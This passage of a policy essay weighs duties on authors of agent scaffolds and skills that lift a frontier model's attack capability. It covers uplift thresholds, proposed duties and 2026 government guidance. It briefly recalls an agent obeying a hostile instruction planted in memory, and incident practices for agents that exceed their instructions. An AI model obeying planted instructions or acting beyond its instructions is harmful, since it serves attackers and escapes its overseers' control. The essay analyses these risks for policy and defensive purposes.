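In this hypothetical case, the lab tested its model in its own harness and got 10%. It has promised to add safeguards once the model can solve 25% of the tasks. Using the allowances from the earlier alert-threshold example (9 points for six months of new scaffolds and 4 for what its own test may have missed), it should act at 25 − 9 − 4 = 12%, so the model passed. The skill then raises the score to 35%, 10 points above the level at which the lab promised to add safeguards. At 1.5 points a month, the lab expected scaffolds to take nearly 17 months to add those 25 points.

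How much a 25-point rise in success rate, from 10% to 35%, helps an attacker depends on why the agent fails. If each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, an attacker with a 10% success rate needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and one with a 35% rate needs six. If the agent always solves the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest, retrying without the skill doesn't help, but the skill makes another quarter of the tasks possible. Running each task three times gives a tester a rough idea of which case applies.

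A trigger could have three conditions:

1. The scaffold adds at least 15 points over the best free scaffold that existed when the lab last tested, and the low end of the 95% interval is also above 15.
2. The score with the scaffold reaches the level at which the lab promised safeguards.
3. The lab hasn't yet put those safeguards in place.

The skill meets the first condition if the test is large enough. With 60 tasks and the run-to-run noise assumed earlier, the interval is about 6 points either way, so the gain is between roughly 19 and 31 points. With 20 tasks, the interval is 11 points either way and the low end drops to 14, so the skill fails the condition and the publisher owes nothing. Whoever applies the rule should set the size of the test, because otherwise authors will choose small ones.

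The comparison with free alternatives matters. If another free skill already reached 32% when the lab ran its test, the publisher's skill adds only 3 points. The lab's figure of 10% is just as wrong, but the mistake isn't the publisher's, because the lab could have downloaded the other skill. Fixing the comparison at the date of the lab's last test also stops a slow climb in which each new skill adds 5 points to the one before and no author adds 15. With a margin of about 6 points either way, the fifth such skill would cross the line, at 25 points above the starting level. The comparison starts afresh once the lab tests again with the new skills.

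The second and third conditions excuse authors whose uplift changes little. A skill that takes a model from 60% to 85% also adds 25 points, but a lab that kept its promise would have added safeguards long before the model reached 60%. A skill that takes a model from 0% to 16% leaves it well below the level at which the lab would act.

The duty would be useful even if the uplift faded with the next model, though critics may object that it would be out of date by the time the author met it. Suppose the next model solves 33% without the skill. Once the lab tests it and adds the safeguards, the third condition no longer holds, and the publisher's duty ends without a repeal. In the months before that, an attacker has an agent that solves 35%, while the lab's safeguards are meant for one that solves 10%. The evidence on fading is also mixed, as the earlier section on measurement found, and the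 same skill might take the new model from 33% to 55%. Testing the skill again with the new model is therefore safer than assuming that the uplift has faded or that it has lasted.

### Direct rules, duties on labs, or guidance

Williams and colleagues wrote the fullest comparison of who should bear such duties. They define "downstream developers" as people who modify somebody else's foundation model, and they count scaffolding as a modification. They exclude people who use an unmodified model for a specific purpose, and the memory company could argue that it belongs in that group. The paper considers three approaches, which lawmakers can combine.

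The most direct option is to regulate downstream developers themselves. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the lab, and honest developers would know what the law requires of them. But the rules would cover many thousands more developers, some of them start-ups or individuals who might leave the market or ignore the law. There may also be too few experts to do so many safety assessments well. And a developer who reaches a model only through the lab's servers may not be able to tell whether a change has weakened the model's safeguards.

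Lawmakers could instead require labs to guard against what others do with their models, for example by vetting customers, monitoring use, leaving larger margins in their tests, and telling customers which changes would exceed those margins. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, and several labs already do some of it. But labs can't foresee every modification, and most of these measures don't work for open-weight models. Labs may also ban useful modifications or watch their customers more closely. Williams and colleagues add that a lab could set up a separate company to do what the lab itself may not, and they suggest closing this loophole by holding whoever has economic control responsible. In the case of scaffolds, a lab might move its strongest harness into an affiliate or a foundation.

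The lightest approach is for governments to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies. Guidance needs no new statute and lets them try out a rule before making it binding, but many small developers may never read it.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, together with duties on labs wherever governments regulate labs. They would hold off on direct rules and have governments watch for harm first. If rules prove necessary, they sketch a test for who should be covered. The original model must already be regulated, and the developer must either have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the lab, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk domains, or heavy use of computing power. A developer who meets the test would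 register with a regulator and show that it hasn't raised the risk too far or has taken measures to counter the increase.

Under this test, the skill publisher is covered only after it learns about the 35%, so it again has an incentive not to measure. The harness company probably isn't covered. The proposal suggests, as a starting point, a threshold of a tenth of the computing that brings a model under regulation. If that figure is 10^26 operations, the company's 10^23 are 1% of the threshold. Williams and colleagues also cite research in which further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and a test based on knowledge would miss a company that did this without noticing. They leave the marketplace operator's position for further research.

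Their comparison with aircraft is useful. To fit a new part to a certified aircraft, a company needs a supplemental certificate, which requires testing how the part affects the whole plane. Whoever makes the change pays for the tests, and this works because few companies modify aircraft and each can afford it. But skills have a million authors, most of whom couldn't afford the tests.

Labs should run these tests because they are better placed to do so than authors. They have versions of their models that don't refuse, sealed networks to attack, and the test tasks themselves. A skill publisher has none of these, and a volunteer who sent 180 attack requests to a rented model might well lose the account. But a lab has to know that a skill exists and is worth testing. Labs also have conflicts of interest, since they sell harnesses that compete with the ones they would be judging and have a reason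 not to find a result that obliges them to restrict their own models. A government testing body could take the doubtful cases, as well as those involving open-weight models, where no lab is in a position to act.

### What governments published in 2026

Governments have chosen guidance so far. In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for organisations that deploy agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive guide of its kind. According to Singapore Legal Advice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*, the framework also affects developers and technology providers.

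In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechNation describes it as best practice for developers, vendors and operators, so it covers scaffold authors. The guidance is voluntary, and nobody can fine the memory company for ignoring it. However, Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells organisations to expect compliance demands to rise and to keep records of how they reduced their risks. Williams and colleagues add that government guidance may affect how courts judge reasonable care. The memory company therefore has a practical reason to read the document.

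In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In October NIST followed with ten principles for agent identity, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal and temporary, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. Organisations would apply the principles according to the risk, including the risk from the skills an agent can use. Harness authors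 would have to build most of this, and NIST accepts that current technology doesn't meet every principle.

Also in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with "scaffolding software that equips it with tools", which is closer to how agents work than anything in the state laws. (Federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because of a September executive order.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They include a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the lab and, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports, voluntary sharing of near-misses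 with NIST and the NSA. The state laws mostly leave out near-misses.

An incident in this sense requires an "uninstructed" action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instruction counts as instructed, so the planted memory entry in the earlier example would not qualify. A criminal's deliberate use of the network-checking skill would not qualify either. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed, although one of the ten covers coordination with affected parties.

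The reporting practices cover events, and the jump from 10% to 35% isn't an incident or a near-miss, since nothing has happened yet. A publisher who measured such a jump would have to guess whom to tell.

### Duties from light to heavy

| Duty | What it takes | Could a volunteer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A page on what the scaffold is for, which models the author tried, and known dangers | Yes |
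| Telling the model supplier | An email with the web address and any test results | Yes |
| Incident reports | Passing on credible reports of harm | Yes, for harm the volunteer hears about |
| Logging | Code that records each tool call | A harness maintainer could, on users' own machines; a skill publisher couldn't |
| Testing before major releases | 360 runs, safe targets and a model that doesn't refuse | Only with outside help |
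| Staged release | Vetted testers first, everyone else later | Partly |
| Liability insurance | A yearly premium and a willing insurer | No |

Telling the model supplier about a skill achieves the most for the effort, since a single email can do more than a ban. If a registry removes a skill, anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name within minutes, so a duty to hold back a published skill will usually fail. But an agent that runs on a lab's model has to send the skill's instructions to the lab before it can follow them, whichever copy it has. A lab that knows about the skill can add a filter, and a filter that looks for the activity instead of the wording also works on rewritten copies. Telling the supplier does nothing about agents that run on open-weight models, because no lab receives the instructions.

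For open-weight models, staged release is the only duty on the list that takes effect before copies exist. The publisher could give the skill to network defenders a few weeks before everyone else, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The publisher can't make the stages long, because a tester may leak the skill and nobody can recall it after that.

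Testing before major releases would burden open-source projects most. With monthly releases, the maintainer of a harness that adds 2 points would need 4,320 runs a year, costing about $8,000 to $168,000. Contributors would leave, or the project would stop calling its releases major. The filter by purpose avoids this, since developers don't describe a general harness as an attack tool. Weil and colleagues propose a further protection that suits scaffolds well. The law would exempt open-source work by default, and a regulator could lift the exemption only by showing that the work materially adds to a specific risk, that milder measures aren't enough, and that the restriction is narrow. In the worked example, the 25 points would be good evidence for the first condition, unless a free rival already reached 32%.

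In the United States, the First Amendment also limits rules about publishing code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order that barred a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A skill is harder for the government to restrict than either program because much of it is English prose. A rule requiring a licence before publication would probably be struck down. A rule requiring a notice is more likely to survive, and export rules provide a precedent. They once required most people who published encryption code to email its web address to the government, and since 2021 they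 have required this only for unusual kinds of encryption. A court might still object to making a volunteer speak. A marketplace that required the notice in its own terms of use would avoid the constitutional question, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

Insurance comes last because, as discussed in the section on liability, an insurer could hardly price a policy for a volunteer. Weil and colleagues regard insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. That combination suits the harness company and the memory company, which have customers an insurer can ask about and income to pay the premiums.

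If the skill met the three conditions, these duties could fall as follows.

| Party | What it would owe |
|---|---|
| The skill publisher | An email to the model's supplier, and a warning in the skill's description |
| The marketplace operator | Requiring the email, counting installs across copies, and limiting the skill to verified accounts while the lab responds |
| The maintainer | Nothing, beyond a contact address for reports |
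| The memory company | Nothing, unless it ships the skill as part of its product |
| The harness company | The same as the publisher, if it bundles the skill; its notice would go to a government body, since no lab supplies its model |
| The lab | A new test with the skill, and its promised safeguards if the result holds |

The heaviest duty falls on the lab, which is already subject to a frontier AI law and made the original promise. A volunteer could meet the publisher's duties in an hour.

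### The case for keeping frontier law narrow

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, praises California's law for covering few companies and for choosing disclosure over technical requirements. It argues that this leaves room for experiment and lets the state learn about risks that have actually appeared before it regulates guesses. These reasons apply more strongly to scaffold authors, who far outnumber labs and have much less money. The evidence of harm is also thin. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce". Malicious skills on ClawHub have since done real damage, but they did it by stealing passwords from the people who installed them, which required no gain in capability.

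Reason Foundation worries that California's threshold of 10^26 operations will become outdated. It reports that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.25×10^25 four years later, and a fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it was written for. The foundation wants California to keep updating its definition. That would help with efficient models, but a scaffold has no training compute, so no compute threshold can cover it. World Internet Conference avoids this problem by defining frontier AI by capability and including agents as well as models. But its definition gives no number, so a company can't easily tell in advance whether it is covered.

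Weil and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which a law would state its purpose and limit later updates to that purpose, for instance to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. If such a clause covered combinations of model and software, a regulator could bring a dangerous scaffold under the law without covering every harness on GitHub. Because the regulator might later interpret the clause too broadly, Weil and colleagues also want regular reviews, published criteria and public comment.

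The foundation also complains that California requires large developers to file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, which could bury useful information under routine paperwork. Yearly reports from every skill publisher would be far worse. A duty on authors to file a notice only when a test result crosses a set threshold would produce no paperwork in other cases.

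Most of this arrangement could start without changing frontier law. Marketplaces could require the notice in their terms, labs could promise in their safety frameworks to test what they receive, and NIST could accept reports of uplift alongside near-miss reports. Lawmakers would have much better grounds for binding authors directly if publishers then refused to send notices, or if serious harm came from scaffolds on open-weight models, where there is no lab to notify.
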